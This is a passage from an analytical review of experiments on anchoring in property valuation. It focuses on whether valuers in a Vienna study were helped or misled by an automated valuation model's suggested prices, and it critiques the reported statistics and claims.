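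A good model's price carries far more information than an altered list price, so a valuer should move towards it. The anchoring index can help determine how far, because it is closely related to weight of advice. Suppose people who saw no number would give an average estimate of x, and everyone who sees a number moves a share w of the way towards it. A group that sees A then averages (1 − w)x + wA, and a group that sees B averages (1 − w)x + wB. The anchoring index is the difference between these averages, w(A − B), divided by A − B, which equals w. An anchoring index of 46% therefore corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.46, provided both groups give their number the same weight.

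If the five experts' average is taken as the starting point, people in Poland gave the low price a weight of about 0.27 and the high price about 0.65. A single weight of 0.46, midway between the two, is good enough for comparing the effects of giving the same weight to numbers of different quality. The table uses an expert whose unaided error is typically 12%. The arbitrary price is 36% too high or too low, about as far out as the Polish anchors, and its errors are unrelated to the expert's. The model has the same 9% error and 0.3 correlation as before.

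| Number the expert sees | Best weight on it | Expert's error with a weight of 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary price | 0.10 | 17.8% |
| Model's price | 0.70 | 8.7% |

The same movement raises the expert's error from 12% to nearly 18% in one case and cuts it to under 9% in the other. With the model, the expert would do even better by moving further. Someone who measured only the movement would report an anchoring index of 46% and might recommend training valuers to resist the model, even though the expert relied on it too little.

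Evidence that professionals move towards the numbers they are shown therefore doesn't establish that models make their valuations worse. It would be more worrying if they moved about as far towards bad numbers as towards good ones, and laboratory studies give some support to this possibility. Plous describes an experiment by George Quattrone and colleagues (1984) in which participants first said whether the average college textbook cost more or less than $7,128.53. Absurd anchors like this one influenced estimates as much as more plausible ones did. Valuers who responded to a model's worst errors in the same way would be giving its suggestions a fixed weight. In the earlier example, a fixed weight cancelled the model's benefits once the model badly undervalued about one home in four.

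Property professionals may do better than that because they know roughly what a house costs, while few people know how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The appraisers in Diaz's experiment did not clearly follow the anonymous expert. Participants in all these studies were also given the number only once, so they could not learn how reliable its source was. A valuer who has checked a model against a hundred completed sales has much better grounds for deciding when to trust it.

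The precision of the price that software displays may also matter. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, a preregistered field experiment on price decisions, builds on earlier findings that more precise prices anchor amateurs more strongly but that very precise ones can backfire with experts. It gives the example of a house listed at €978,781.63, the kind of figure a model will produce unless its designers round it. However, the earlier findings come from bargaining, where an oddly exact demand may look like a tactic, and a valuer has less reason to read anything into a computer's extra digits.

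### Early attempts to reduce anchoring with software

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring, and each suggests a different remedy. Evans, Lausberg and Sui Sang How (2019) review the field in *Reducing Property Appraisal Bias with Decision Support Systems* and explain that people who start from their own number tend to adjust it only until they reach a plausible answer. Software might help them keep adjusting by making further checks easier. A number that comes from someone else may instead bring to mind evidence that agrees with it, in which case software would have to show the valuer other evidence.

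The first attempt to reduce anchoring with software failed. Joey George and colleagues (2000) built a valuation program and tested it with a version of the Tucson experiment. Evans and colleagues report that participants still anchored on the list price despite a warning message. The layout of the evidence may have more effect. Tim Havard (2001) found that presenting data in a table could reduce bias in commercial valuations, although it remained unclear by how much.

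Alan Tidwell and Paul Gallimore (2014) tried giving people better access to market data, in an experiment from Tidwell's doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation into Appraisal Bias* (2011). Participants valued vacant industrial land. They were randomly assigned to see or not see an anonymous expert's valuation, which was deliberately low, and to work with or without CoStar, a commercial database of property sales with tools for analysing them.

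The software let participants search for comparable sales, but did not warn them or correct their answers. Participants who had it considered more of the available market information. Valuations made without it were lopsided and diverged from one another. Evans and colleagues say, with appropriate caution, that the experiment supports the idea that a computer system "may subdue" anchoring.

Better evidence would explain this result even if valuers think the same way as before. A valuer who has found six good comparable sales makes smaller errors than one who has found two, and should give the anonymous expert less weight, much as if the valuer had moved from an unfamiliar area to a familiar one. The explanation may not matter much to working valuers, since they depend less on a poor number either way. But the experiment gives little reason to expect the same benefit from software that adds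 warnings and prompts but no information.

Carsten Lausberg and Anja Dust (2017) tested software of that second kind in Germany with 43 experts and 46 novices, who valued an office building. The anchor was a low book value, which is the property's value in its owner's accounts. Each participant used one of three versions of a spreadsheet that Lausberg and Dust had written. The standard version only did the calculation. A second version added a message explaining anchoring and a slider for adjusting the final figure. The full version took users through each step in order, made them compare sources of market data, and checked their entries.

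According to Evans and colleagues, valuations from the full version showed less anchoring and less spread than those from the other two. Users also took longer with the full version, and Lausberg and Dust attribute the narrower spread partly to this. The version with only a message and a slider was less effective and still produced some extreme valuations, perhaps because the message was unclear.

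The statistical strength of the German result is hard to judge. Evans and colleagues write that the difference was not significant at the 5% level, but they also write that the study gave some evidence of a benefit at the 1% level. These statements cannot both be true of the same test, because any result that is significant at the 1% level is also significant at the 5% level.

### The South African experiment

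Evans and colleagues adapted the German spreadsheet for South Africa. They invited 1,345 professional valuers and 183 students to take part. Both groups were offered entry in a prize draw, and the valuers were also offered an hour of continuing-training credit. Only about 3% of the valuers responded, so those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Removing unusable entries left 42 valuers and 46 students.

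Participants valued a fictitious office building in central Cape Town with 1,368 square metres of space and ten parking bays. They received a memorandum with rents, operating costs and other market data. It also mentioned that the owner had a sale pending at 11 million rand, a price based on an unsanctioned expert opinion. The researchers had deliberately set this price low to serve as the anchor.

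The spreadsheet used the income approach. Average rents in the building's existing leases were R112.50 per square metre and R870 per parking bay each month, or R1.95 million a year in total. Suppose a valuer starts with that income, then subtracts 5% for vacancies and 30% of the remainder for expenses. That leaves about R1.30 million, which the valuer divides by the capitalisation rate, the yearly return that buyers expect on such a building. A rate of 9% gives a value of R14.4 million, 10% gives R13.0 million, and 11.8% gives R11.0 million, the same as the anchor. These deductions and capitalisation rates are invented, but they show how a valuer with R11 million in mind could reach that figure through several choices that each look defensible.

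Half the participants received the standard version, which left all these choices to them. The other half received a support version, which worked as follows:

1. The user ticked which of nine nearby buildings were truly comparable, and a chart showed the average asking rent for those buildings.
2. The user rated five sources of market data for objectivity, relevance and how up to date they were.
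3. The user rated the building's tenants, condition and location, and then chose a rent.
4. The program helped with the remaining figures, such as expenses, and gave a warning if an entry looked implausible.
5. A final "sanity check" explained anchoring and offered a slider for adjusting the valuation.

The table shows the results in millions of rand. The last column is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average valuation.

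| Group and version | People | Average valuation | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, standard | 21 | 14.52 | 2.17 | 15.0% |
| Experts, support | 21 | 14.30 | 1.85 | 12.9% |
| Students, standard | 26 | 13.41 | 2.06 | 15.4% |
| Students, support | 20 | 12.40 | 1.65 | 13.3% |

In both groups, the spread was narrower with the support version, but neither difference was close to statistical significance. If the software had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the experts' in about 75% of such experiments, and one at least as large as the students' in about 33%. For the two groups combined, the figure was 89%. The abstract describes the results as "not being as robust as expected".

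The experiment was also too small to show that the software was useless. If valuations follow a bell curve, reliably detecting a fall in the standard deviation from 2.17 to 1.85 would take roughly 300 experts in each group, and the study had 21. Its firmest finding is that the experts disagreed widely. With the standard version, the highest expert valuation was 78% above the lowest, although everyone had read the same memorandum. Sui Sang How (2016), in *Reducing the property appraisal bias with decision support systems*, the thesis behind the study, calls this variance a concern.

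The evidence on anchoring is even weaker, because Evans and colleagues did not measure the effect directly and had no group that valued the building without seeing the R11 million anchor. They took a change made after the final warning as a sign that the person had been anchoring. Of the 41 people who used the support version, 16 changed their valuation, and only three of these were experts. But nine of the 16 lowered their valuation, moving it towards the anchor. The researchers suggest that the message may have confused them.

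The researchers then excluded the people who had lowered their valuations and found that the average valuation of the rest rose by 1.37%. This average could not have fallen, because the remaining people had all either raised their valuations or left them unchanged. With everyone included, the average fell by 0.38%.

The average valuations also don't support the study's conclusion that the software can help reduce anchoring. Since the anchor was low, people less influenced by it should have given higher valuations. But the averages were lower with the support version in both groups, by about R0.2 million for experts and R1 million for students. The difference may be due to chance, or the software may have steered users towards lower rents for reasons unrelated to the anchor.

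Evans and colleagues suggest that the German software helped more because German valuers had not realised how many decisions a valuation involves, while South African valuers may have been more aware of this. That explanation can't be tested with the data. Lausberg co-wrote both studies, so the second was not an independent check on the first.

### Agreement between valuers is not accuracy

Evans and colleagues do not report how far valuations were from a sale price, either in their own experiment or in their accounts of the earlier software experiments. The South African building was fictitious, so it had no sale price. They say that the full German version produced "more accurate market values", but they do not say by what standard. *Reducing the property appraisal bias* (Dust, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes a series of these experiments with two fictitious properties and one real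 one that was for sale at the time. A later sale of that property could have supplied a standard, but the aim was to study differences between valuers.

Reducing those differences has some value in itself. A valuation should not depend heavily on which valuer handles the file, and a wide spread means that at least some valuers are far from the right answer. But valuers can agree closely and still be wrong. If a flat sells for €400,000, three valuers who put it at €370,000, €400,000 and €430,000 have an average error of 5%. Three who put it at €345,000, €350,000 and €355,000 agree much more closely, but their average error is 12.5%.

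This matters more for a model's suggestion than for a program that only organises the evidence, because a suggestion gives every valuer the same number. If each valuer moves a share w of the way towards it, the spread between their estimates shrinks by w, whether the number is right or wrong. For example, the converted chapel sells for €400,000, but the model prices it at €300,000. Valuers whose unaided estimates centre on the sale price, with a standard deviation of 12%, would average €354,000 if w were 0.46. The standard deviation would fall to about 6.5% of the sale price, but their typical error would rise from 12% to about 13%.

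In Vienna, too, most of the experts agreed with the model's suggested price for a flat that had sold for much less. If three valuers see the same suggestion and give similar valuations, a lender might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

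## The Vienna experiment: design and average accuracy

Unlike the researchers who studied anchoring, Kmen and colleagues gave working professionals a price from a real automated valuation model and compared their valuations with the flats' sale prices. They claim in their abstract that experts were most accurate when they had the model's help. The averages in the paper suggest the opposite, and the design can't show whether the suggestion helped or harmed.

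### The participants

Seven of the 13 participants were appraisers and six were agents, all from one company. Nine had more than five years' experience, averaging 15.1 years, and the four juniors averaged 1.75. Six rated their knowledge of the Viennese apartment market as excellent, five as good and two as OK. They were less confident about the task itself, and only one claimed to be excellent at predicting the price per square metre of a new flat.

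Kmen and colleagues give practical reasons for the small number. Participants had to know the local market and meet legal requirements for using certain tools and databases. Company executives also had to approve the use of those tools and let an experimenter watch their staff at work. Valuing a flat was slow work, which limited how many each person could complete.

Everyone worked at their own office computer, in supervised sessions of one to six people, and could not talk to the others. The experts had the software and files they use every day, which makes the experiment more realistic than most. But people at one company may share methods and sources, so their errors may be more alike than those of 13 valuers from different firms.

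### Fifteen flats sold in late 2023

Each expert estimated the sale price per square metre of 15 flats that had sold in the second half of 2023. All were new or refurbished and had been sold by a developer for first occupation. The researchers started with 130 suitable sales and kept only one per building, which left 29. They sorted these by size and part of the city, then chose five for each of three conditions so that every set covered a range of both. They also checked the company's records to exclude any flat that a participant had already valued or listed.

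The researchers chose the flats without seeing their prices, so they could not favour flats that suited the model, but they also could not check that the three sets were equally hard to value. They kept any unusual sales in the sets because real markets contain them.

Using unsold flats would have ensured that nobody could know the sale price. Kmen and colleagues considered this impractical because they could not tell which flats would sell, or when. From 2021 to 2023, builders completed an average of about 5,200 new flats a year, while buyers purchased about 3,200. An estimate also goes out of date if the flat stays on the market for months.

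The experts therefore made their valuations in May 2024, after the properties had sold. They knew how the market had moved up to each sale and for several months afterwards, while the model had no data from after 2022 and had to forecast. This gave the experts an advantage over the model, but it was the same in every condition.

### A model built mainly on location

The model used XGBoost, a program for building boosted decision trees, and learned from 21,736 sales of new flats between 2018 and 2022. An earlier version, described in *Location, Location, Location* (Kmen, Navratil and Giannopoulos, 2024), was trained on sales from the Austrian land register. Anyone can get sale details from this register for a fee. In Germany, people must show a legitimate interest, and research does not count as one. Researchers without access to sale prices often use asking prices instead, but two Austrian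 property websites found gaps of up to 21% between the two in 2020.

The 2024 version had 200 features, but only five came from the sale record: floor area, date, and whether the flat was new, a penthouse or an investment purchase. Most of the rest described the surroundings, such as the walking distance to an underground station or the number of restaurants nearby. The researchers left out interest rates and government policy to focus on the effects of location. For the experiment, they added crime figures, consumer prices and types of buyer and seller.

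To choose the final version, the researchers trained models on sales up to 2021 and tested them on sales from 2022. The best one used five years of data and had a MAPE of 14%. They then retrained it on data up to the end of 2022.

Kmen also works for OTTO Immobilien, a Viennese property company, and the trained models belong to a company outside the university. These commercial ties are a reason to compare the claims closely with the figures, though they don't invalidate the results.

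### What the experts saw

In condition A, the experts had only the information that the model used, set out in tables and charts. This included basic details of the flat and figures on its neighbourhood, local incomes, education and infrastructure. The experts had no comparable sales and could not use other tools. Kmen and colleagues acknowledge that the format suited a machine better than a person.

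Condition B was much closer to ordinary work. The experts received the flat's basic details, its completion date, a map link with street-level photographs, nearby sales from 2022, and a history of local prices from 2018 to 2022. They could use any other tool except a database of sale prices, which would have contained the answer. The nearby sales replaced what the experts would normally have looked up there.

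Condition C was the same as B, with the model's price added. The experts saw that price before recording any estimate of their own, as they might at work, so the experiment cannot measure weight of advice.

All 13 experts worked under all three conditions. The researchers varied the order with a Latin square, which spreads each condition across the first, second and third positions, so that practice or tiredness would not consistently favour one condition. But they didn't rotate the flats, so nobody valued the same flat both with and without the suggestion.

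The experts did not visit any of the flats, so they had less private information than usual with which to improve on the model. New flats also have less hidden wear than older homes, which probably makes them easier for a model to price.

### A model's price presented as a colleague's

The researchers told the experts that the price in C came from a human expert, because they were concerned that people who knew it came from a machine might trust it too much or too little. The university's ethics committee reviewed the deception. The researchers told participants about it afterwards, and none objected.

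The result therefore describes how professionals respond to a price they believe came from a colleague. They may respond differently if they know it came from a model. Other researchers have tested this on lay people. Kmen and colleagues recommend telling participants the true source of the price in future studies.

They also write that the deception prevented anchoring, which is unlikely because valuers working in unfamiliar areas in earlier experiments followed an anonymous expert's figure. Attributing the figure to a human may remove suspicion of machines, but valuers can still anchor on it.

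The experts also learned that the price might be off by 15% in either direction. The paper describes this as a possible average margin of error, so individual errors could be larger. If a model's errors follow a bell curve and average 14%, as this model's did on the 2022 sales, about four in ten will exceed 15%. In C, two of the five errors did. An expert who took 15% as the maximum error would have trusted the price too much.

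### Average errors in the three conditions

The table gives the average errors and the share of the experts' estimates that were closer to the sale price than the model's. Each condition produced 65 estimates, from 13 experts and five flats.

| Condition | Model's average error | Experts' average error | Estimates closer than the model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model's data only | 10.5% | 18.3% | 24 of 65 (37%) |
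| B: usual tools | 9.1% | 11.7% | 30 of 65 (46%) |
| C: usual tools and the suggestion | 13.8% | Roughly 12% to 16% (estimated) | 36 of 65 (55%) |

The experts' figure for C is an estimate because Kmen and colleagues don't state the experts' average error there in the text. They do report that the gap between the experts' average error and the model's was smallest in C. The gap in B was 2.6 percentage points, so the experts' average in C must be within 2.6 points of the model's 13.8%, or between 11.2% and 16.4%.

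The results for individual flats suggest an overall average error of about 14%, near the middle of that range. The experts' errors averaged 9.6% across three of the five flats. On a fourth, most estimates were about 20% too low. On the fifth, two experts were within 5% of the sale price, but the other 11 were off by more than 15%, and most of them agreed with a suggestion that was wrong by 31.5%. The open *Repository for the Expert–Machine Prediction Experiments* contains the raw answers, sale prices and model predictions needed to calculate the exact figure.

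### The gain from ordinary tools

Between A and B, the experts' average error fell by more than a third, from 18.3% to 11.7%. The flats in B may have been slightly easier to value, since the model's error also fell, by 1.4 percentage points. Subtracting the model's improvement from the experts' leaves about five percentage points.

This improvement came from letting the experts use maps, comparable sales and their own methods instead of tables designed for a machine. The suggestion played no part, since the experts did not see it in either condition. Few valuers would work under the restrictions in A, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much they would gain from new software.

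Comparing C with A doesn't isolate the effect of the model's suggestion, because the experts in C also had their usual tools. Their average error was about four percentage points lower in C than in A, and Kmen and colleagues describe a clear improvement for most of them, but the tools alone had already brought the error down to 11.7%. The researchers conclude that the experts' own methods seem to have mattered more than the model's assistance.

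### Testing the claim of highest accuracy

Comparing B and C tests the effect of the suggestion, because the two were meant to differ only in whether the experts saw the model's price. The experts' average error rose from 11.7% without the price to about 14% with it. Kmen and colleagues claim in their abstract that the experts achieved "the highest accuracy" with the model's help, which is wrong if accuracy means average error.

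The claim is also false for the number of accurate estimates. The next table adds up the paper's results for each flat. The first three columns overlap because an estimate within 5% also counts as within 10% and 15%.

| Condition | Within 5% | Within 10% | Within 15% | More than 15% out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 28 | 37 |
| B | 20 | 34 | 45 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 30 | 36 | 29 |

The experts did best in B at every threshold. The abstract's claim may rest on the share of estimates that beat the model, which was highest in C, or on one flat in C that all 13 experts valued to within 15%. Kmen and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they describe the results of collaboration as "mixed" and say that the badly priced flats in C make C hard to compare with B.

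The higher error in C does not show that the suggestion made the experts worse. The flats in C were harder for the model, and at least one would probably have been hard for most valuers too, because it had sold at an unusually low price. If the experts without the suggestion had been 2.6 points less accurate than the model on these flats, as they were in B, their average error would have been 16.4%, so an assisted error of 14% would be an improvement. That assumption may be wrong, because a flat that is hard for the model may be easy for someone who knows the street.

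Kmen and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by removing two flats from each condition, which brought the model's average error to 5.5% in B and 5.4% in C. The experts' average error was then 9.1% in B and 9.6% in C, although individual experts' results changed a great deal in both directions. The adjusted comparison still shows no average gain from the suggestion. However, only three flats remained in each condition, chosen because the model had priced them fairly well, so the comparison can't show what happens when the suggestion is badly wrong.

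Complementarity (experts and model together being more accurate than either alone) is just as hard to judge. The assisted experts' average error of about 14% is too close to the model's 13.8% to show which was more accurate, and nobody measured the experts' accuracy on the same flats without the suggestion.

### How much could be chance

Kmen and colleagues present their study as descriptive and exploratory. They did not use inferential statistics, which estimate how much of a difference chance could explain, arguing that these methods do not suit a small, specialised group. Yet they write that workload showed "no significant differences" and that seniority had no statistically significant effect. Without a test, these statements can only mean that the differences looked small or inconsistent.

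The choice of flats alone could explain the difference of 4.7 points between the model's average errors in B and C. By a rough calculation, if the model's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 14%, its average error over five randomly chosen flats would typically be about five points above or below that figure. The model's error of 13.8% in C was almost the same as in its test on the 2022 sales, so the flats in A and B may have been unusually easy for it, rather than those in C unusually hard.

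The same luck affects the experts' averages, because they all valued the same 15 flats. Recruiting another hundred experts would make the average for those flats more precise, but testing whether the result holds for other flats would require a larger set.

### Why beating the model is a poor test

The share of estimates that beat the model rose from 37% in A to 46% in B and 55% in C. Kmen and colleagues take the 55% as a sign that the model provided effective support, reasoning that its price was useful if an expert who had seen it did better than the model.

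The experts beat the model in 36 of 65 cases (55%), which is close to what random adjustments would produce. An expert who moved each suggestion slightly up or down at random would beat the model about half the time, or in 32 or 33 cases, because a small move is as likely to be towards the sale price as away from it.

A worse model is also easier to beat. Where the suggestion was off by 31.5%, an expert who was off by 29% still counted as doing better. In B, the model's average error was only 9.1%, and the experts still beat it almost half the time without seeing its price.

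The share also doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss. Someone who beats the model by one point on each of three flats and loses by 20 points on each of the other two has a success rate of 60%, but their average error is 7.4 points higher than the model's. This is why the experts could beat the model more than half the time in C without a clearly lower average error.

The shrinking gap between the experts' average and the model's has a similar weakness, because an expert who copied every suggestion would have reduced the gap to zero without adding anything. This weakens Kmen and colleagues' interpretation of the small gap in C as a sign that collaboration could work.

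### Time, effort and what the experts found useful

The fastest expert took less than a minute per flat. The slowest took about an hour and a half for all 15, with up to 12 minutes on a single flat. Most people were quickest in A, probably because they had less to read and nothing to look up.

The model produced its prices in a fraction of a second. The significant reduction in time that Kmen and colleagues report in their abstract comes from using the model instead of an expert. They do not claim that experts worked faster in C than in B, and there is no obvious reason to expect it, since experts in C had the same evidence to check and one more number to consider.

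After each condition, the experts completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on the demands of a task. They rated each demand from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Average mental demand was 3.38 in A and B and 3.31 in C. Average effort rose from 2.38 in A to 2.69 in B and 2.92 in C, so the suggestion did not make the work feel easier. With 13 experts, however, the increase from B to C is equivalent to three of them choosing a rating one point higher.

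The experts also rated how helpful each kind of information was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In C, comparable sales and the history of local prices averaged 2.15, the flat's basic details 2.23 and the experts' own research 2.46. The suggested price came last at 2.62, although most experts stayed close to it even on the two flats where it was badly wrong. The estate agents in Tucson were similarly reluctant to acknowledge that the list price had influenced them.

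## The Vienna experiment: ordinary flats, unusual flats and rejected suggestions

In condition C, the experts saw the model's price, which was fairly close for three flats and badly wrong for two. The overall average does not show how differently the experts did across these five flats. The table labels them C1 to C5, in the order the experts valued them. It also includes B3, the flat on which the model did worst in condition B, where the experts did not see the model's price.

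| Flat | Model's error | Experts within 5% | Within 10% | Within 15% | More than 15% out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 21% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| C2 | 2.5% | 4 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| C3 | 9.2% | 6 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| C4 | 4.5% | 6 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| C5 | 31.5% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| B3 (price not shown) | 19% | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The model's error on C4 is calculated from the averages that Kmen and colleagues report. Their last column is headed "20% or more" but appears to count every error above 15%. The last two columns add up to 13 for every flat, which would leave no errors between 15% and 20%, yet two of the four large errors the paper lists for C4 fall in that range (17.3% and 18.2%). The other two were 22.6% and 71.9%.

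### Three flats that the model priced fairly well

The suggestion's best result was C3, where all 13 experts came within 15% of the sale price and six came within 5%. Even if every estimate had the largest error its column in the table allows, the experts' average error would be about 8.8%, less than the 9.2% error of the model's suggested price.

On C2 and C4, the experts would have done better to copy the model's estimate. Their average error on C2 was at least 8%, more than three times the model's, and one expert was 34% too high. On C4 their average error was at least 11%, and a large part of that came from a single estimate that was 72% too high.

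The difference is partly due to how far the model's suggested prices were from the sale prices. The suggestion for C2 was so close that an expert could improve on it only by adjusting it by less than 5 percentage points in the right direction. For C3, any adjustment of up to about 18 points in the right direction brought the estimate closer to the sale price. A valuer who makes small adjustments to every suggestion will therefore tend to worsen the most accurate ones and improve those that are less accurate.

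Experts who saw no suggestion did nearly as well on similar flats. In condition B, the model priced four flats to within 15%, and between 9 and 11 of the 13 experts did the same on each, compared with 10, 13 and 9 for C2, C3 and C4. Any gain on ordinary flats was too small to distinguish from the variation between flats.

### Two bad prices that almost everyone accepted

The model's price for C1 was about 21% too low. Most of the experts' estimates were about 20% too low, and nobody came within 10% of the sale price. The estimates were also closer together than on any other flat in C. The experts could not talk to each other, so their agreement must have come from what they had in common, which included the suggestion, the comparable sales and their employer.

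The model's price for C5 was 31.5% too high, so an expert had to cut it by at least a fifth to come within 5% of the sale price. Two experts, labelled Expert 4 and Expert 5 in the paper, did so. Both had less than five years' experience. Most of the others agreed with the model.

The model undervalued flat B3 by almost 19%, about as much as it undervalued C1, but the experts never saw the model's price for B3. More than half of them were more accurate than the model. Six came within 15%, compared with two on C1, and the best estimate was off by 7%. Kmen and colleagues suggest that these experts may have known similar properties or the location, or made better use of clues about the surroundings.

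The suggestion may have stopped the experts from using what they knew, but C1 and B3 are different flats, and B3 may have had more visible signs of a high price. The difference could also be due to chance. Even if every expert's answer were an independent trial, a gap as wide as six against two would occur about one time in five when the suggestion had no effect.

Two further results make it less certain that the model's suggestions misled the experts. All 13 experts undervalued B3 without any help from the model, so the evidence they shared with it was already leading them to price too low, and the same could have happened on C1. In condition A, the experts had only the model's data and saw no suggestion. The model's price for the last flat there was very poor, and 10 of the 13 experts also missed by more than 15%, so experts can misprice the same flat as the model without being misled by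 it.

How strongly the suggestion influenced the experts on C1 depends on what they would have said without it. Take an expert who ended up 20% too low:

- If their own estimate would have been exactly right, they gave the model a weight of about 0.94, which is close to copying it.
- If they would have been 15% too low, the weight was about 0.8.
- If they would have been 20% too low anyway, the suggestion did not move them at all.

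Nobody recorded the experts' own estimates for C1, so these possibilities remain open.

### Leaving out the flats with the worst prices

After Kmen and colleagues removed two flats from each of conditions B and C, the averages were similar, but individual experts differed widely. The table lists each expert's average error on the three remaining flats in each condition, from the expert who improved most to the one who worsened most.

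| Expert | B: no suggestion | C: with suggestion | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.7% | 4.2% | −13.5 |
| 7 | 17.4% | 4.0% | −13.4 |
| 4 | 15.3% | 2.9% | −12.4 |
| 2 | 11.2% | 3.6% | −7.6 |
| 1 | 7.8% | 4.6% | −3.2 |
| 12 | 10.5% | 8.2% | −2.3 |
| 9 | 5.1% | 4.0% | −1.1 |
| 11 | 9.8% | 9.6% | −0.2 |
| 6 | 3.8% | 4.8% | +1.0 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 12.5% | +8.1 |
| 3 | 11.3% | 21.9% | +10.6 |
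| 13 | 1.5% | 15.8% | +14.3 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 29.4% | +26.2 |
| **Average of experts** | 9.1% | 9.6% | +0.5 |
| **Median of experts** | 9.8% | 4.8% | −5.0 |
| **Model alone** | 5.5% | 5.4% | −0.1 |

Eight of the 13 experts were more accurate with the suggestion, and the median expert's error fell by half. The average error still rose slightly because a few experts got much worse. If just one of the 39 estimates were removed, Expert 5's for C4, which was 72% too high, the average error in C would be about 8.0%, lower than the average without the suggestion.

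The result changes direction when one estimate is removed, so it can't support a general claim that suggestions help or harm valuers. That estimate still belongs in the analysis, because a bad outcome isn't a valid reason to exclude it and a client who received that valuation would have suffered the whole error. The count of eight improvements is also weak evidence. A coin tossed 13 times gives eight or more heads about 29% of the time, and the eight include Expert 11, who improved by only 0.2 points.

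The median describes a typical expert, who did well in C, while the average counts rare, very large errors in full. Those errors matter a great deal to a lender. Someone deciding whether to introduce suggestions would want both figures and an explanation of why a few people went so far wrong.

The model's average error on the three flats in C was 5.4%. The experts who improved most had errors of 15% to 18% in B and 3% to 4% in C, slightly lower than the model's. Staying close to the suggestions would have produced most of that gain. Seven of the 13 experts had a lower average error than the model on these flats, but the group's average error was more than four percentage points higher than if everyone had copied the model's suggestions.

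The four most accurate experts in B (Experts 13, 5, 6 and 10) all did worse in C, while the three least accurate improved the most. Kmen and colleagues propose that the suggestion disrupted some people's judgement, and that experts with strong intuitions may reject a good price that contradicts them. Part of the pattern is probably luck, because three flats are a very short test. An expert with an average error of 1.5% was almost certainly lucky as well as skilful, and is likely to do worse next time with or without a suggestion.

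How the researchers chose which flats to remove also affects the comparison. They first removed the two flats in C and the one in B with the largest model errors. The model's average error was still higher in B than in C, so they also removed its next-worst flat in B. The reported averages imply that the model's error on that flat was only about 10%, barely above the 9.2% on C3, which they kept. This procedure makes the two sets equally hard for the model, but one could still be quite a bit harder than the other for a person.

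### Ten large departures from the suggested price

The experts knew that the suggested price might be off by about 15%. Of their 65 estimates in C, 10 differed from it by more than that. Eight of these were less accurate than the model's price, and the two more accurate ones were Experts 4 and 5's estimates of C5.

Accepting a bad price and rejecting a good one are different mistakes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Training valuers to be more sceptical might have helped on C1 and C5 but led to more bad adjustments on C2 and C4. The table separates the two situations. It gives ranges because the paper identifies the expert and flat for only seven of the eight harmful departures.

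| Suggested prices | Estimates | More than 15% from the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the sale price (C2, C3, C4) | 39 | 7 or 8 |
| More than 20% from the sale price (C1, C5) | 26 | 2 or 3 |

The experts rejected good prices at a higher rate than bad ones, the opposite of what a lender would want. But this result rests on very few people. Expert 3 made three of the harmful departures, and Experts 5 and 13 made two each. The other ten hardly ever moved far from the suggestion, whether it was good or bad.

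The 15% cutoff also leaves out smaller corrections. The two experts who came within 15% of C1's sale price must have raised the suggestion by at least 8%, because they either noticed something or guessed well, but they did not raise it enough to count among the ten.

In four of the five harmful departures on C3 and C4, the experts were right to lower the model's price but lowered it too much. Its prices for these flats must have been too high, because Kmen and colleagues mark estimates 10.4% and 17.3% below the sale price as major deviations from the model's prices. Expert 5's estimate for C3 counts as harmful because it was 10.4% too low, while the model's price was 9.2% too high. The midpoint of the two would have been within 1% of the sale price.

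Taking the midpoint would have made all four of those reductions more accurate. It would also have beaten the model on C3, but not on C4, where the model was already close. This fits the theory of averaging, in which errors on opposite sides of the sale price partly cancel. It also suggests that a second step, a software prompt for valuers who have moved a long way to consider moving back, might catch some of the worst errors, although it would have spoiled both successful estimates of C5.

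Expert 4 came closest to doing what a lender would want. On C2, C3 and C4, where the suggestions were good, Expert 4 had the lowest average error in the group, at 2.9%. On C5, where the suggestion was bad, Expert 4 rejected it and came within 5% of the sale price. Expert 4's only poor valuation was of C1, which everyone else also got wrong. This could be skill in telling good prices from bad, but Expert 4's average error had been 15.3% in the trimmed version of B, and one good run among 13 people is not surprising.

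*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* predicts that people give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it does not. This would explain how the same expert could accept bad prices and make good ones worse, but it does not fit the Vienna figures particularly well. If the experts' own estimates had been near the sale prices, a constant weight would have left their valuations furthest from the suggestions on C1 and C5, where the suggestions were furthest from the sale prices. Instead, most of the large departures were on the other three flats. Perhaps the experts would have misjudged C1 and C5 without the suggestions, or perhaps a few of them gave the suggestions very different weights on different flats.

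### Caution, fatigue, seniority and luck

Kmen and colleagues propose that the experts were cautious on C1 because it was the first flat they valued in that condition, and that they then grew more confident and began to challenge the suggested price on C2. The small spread on C1 and the longer time the experts spent on it are consistent with this caution. But people usually take longer over the first item in a new format, whatever they think of the advice. The experts also saw no results until the debriefing, so they had no feedback on C1 that could justify trusting the suggestion less on C2.

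The researchers suggest mild fatigue as a reason for the poor estimates of C5, the last of the five flats, but acknowledge that it was not evident in condition B. The last flat in B had 11 of 13 estimates within 15%, the most of any flat in that condition. Tiredness alone can't explain why the experts did so well on that flat and so badly on C5. A better test would compare the experts who started the day with condition C to those who finished with it.

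A more basic weakness of the position explanations is that C1 always came first and C5 always came last, so the effect of position can't be separated from the effect of the flat itself. Shuffling the five flats for each expert would easily have solved this. Given the fixed order, the simplest explanation for both flats is that the experts saw nothing in the evidence to suggest the price was wrong.

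Seniority does not explain much either. Both experts who successfully rejected the price of C5 were among the four juniors in the group of 13, which would happen by chance about one time in 13. This might hint that juniors were less attached to a colleague's figure, but one of the two, Expert 5, also produced the 72% error. Expert 3, who had 22 years' experience, rejected all three good prices. Kmen and colleagues see a slight tendency for juniors to benefit more from the model, but no reliable effect.

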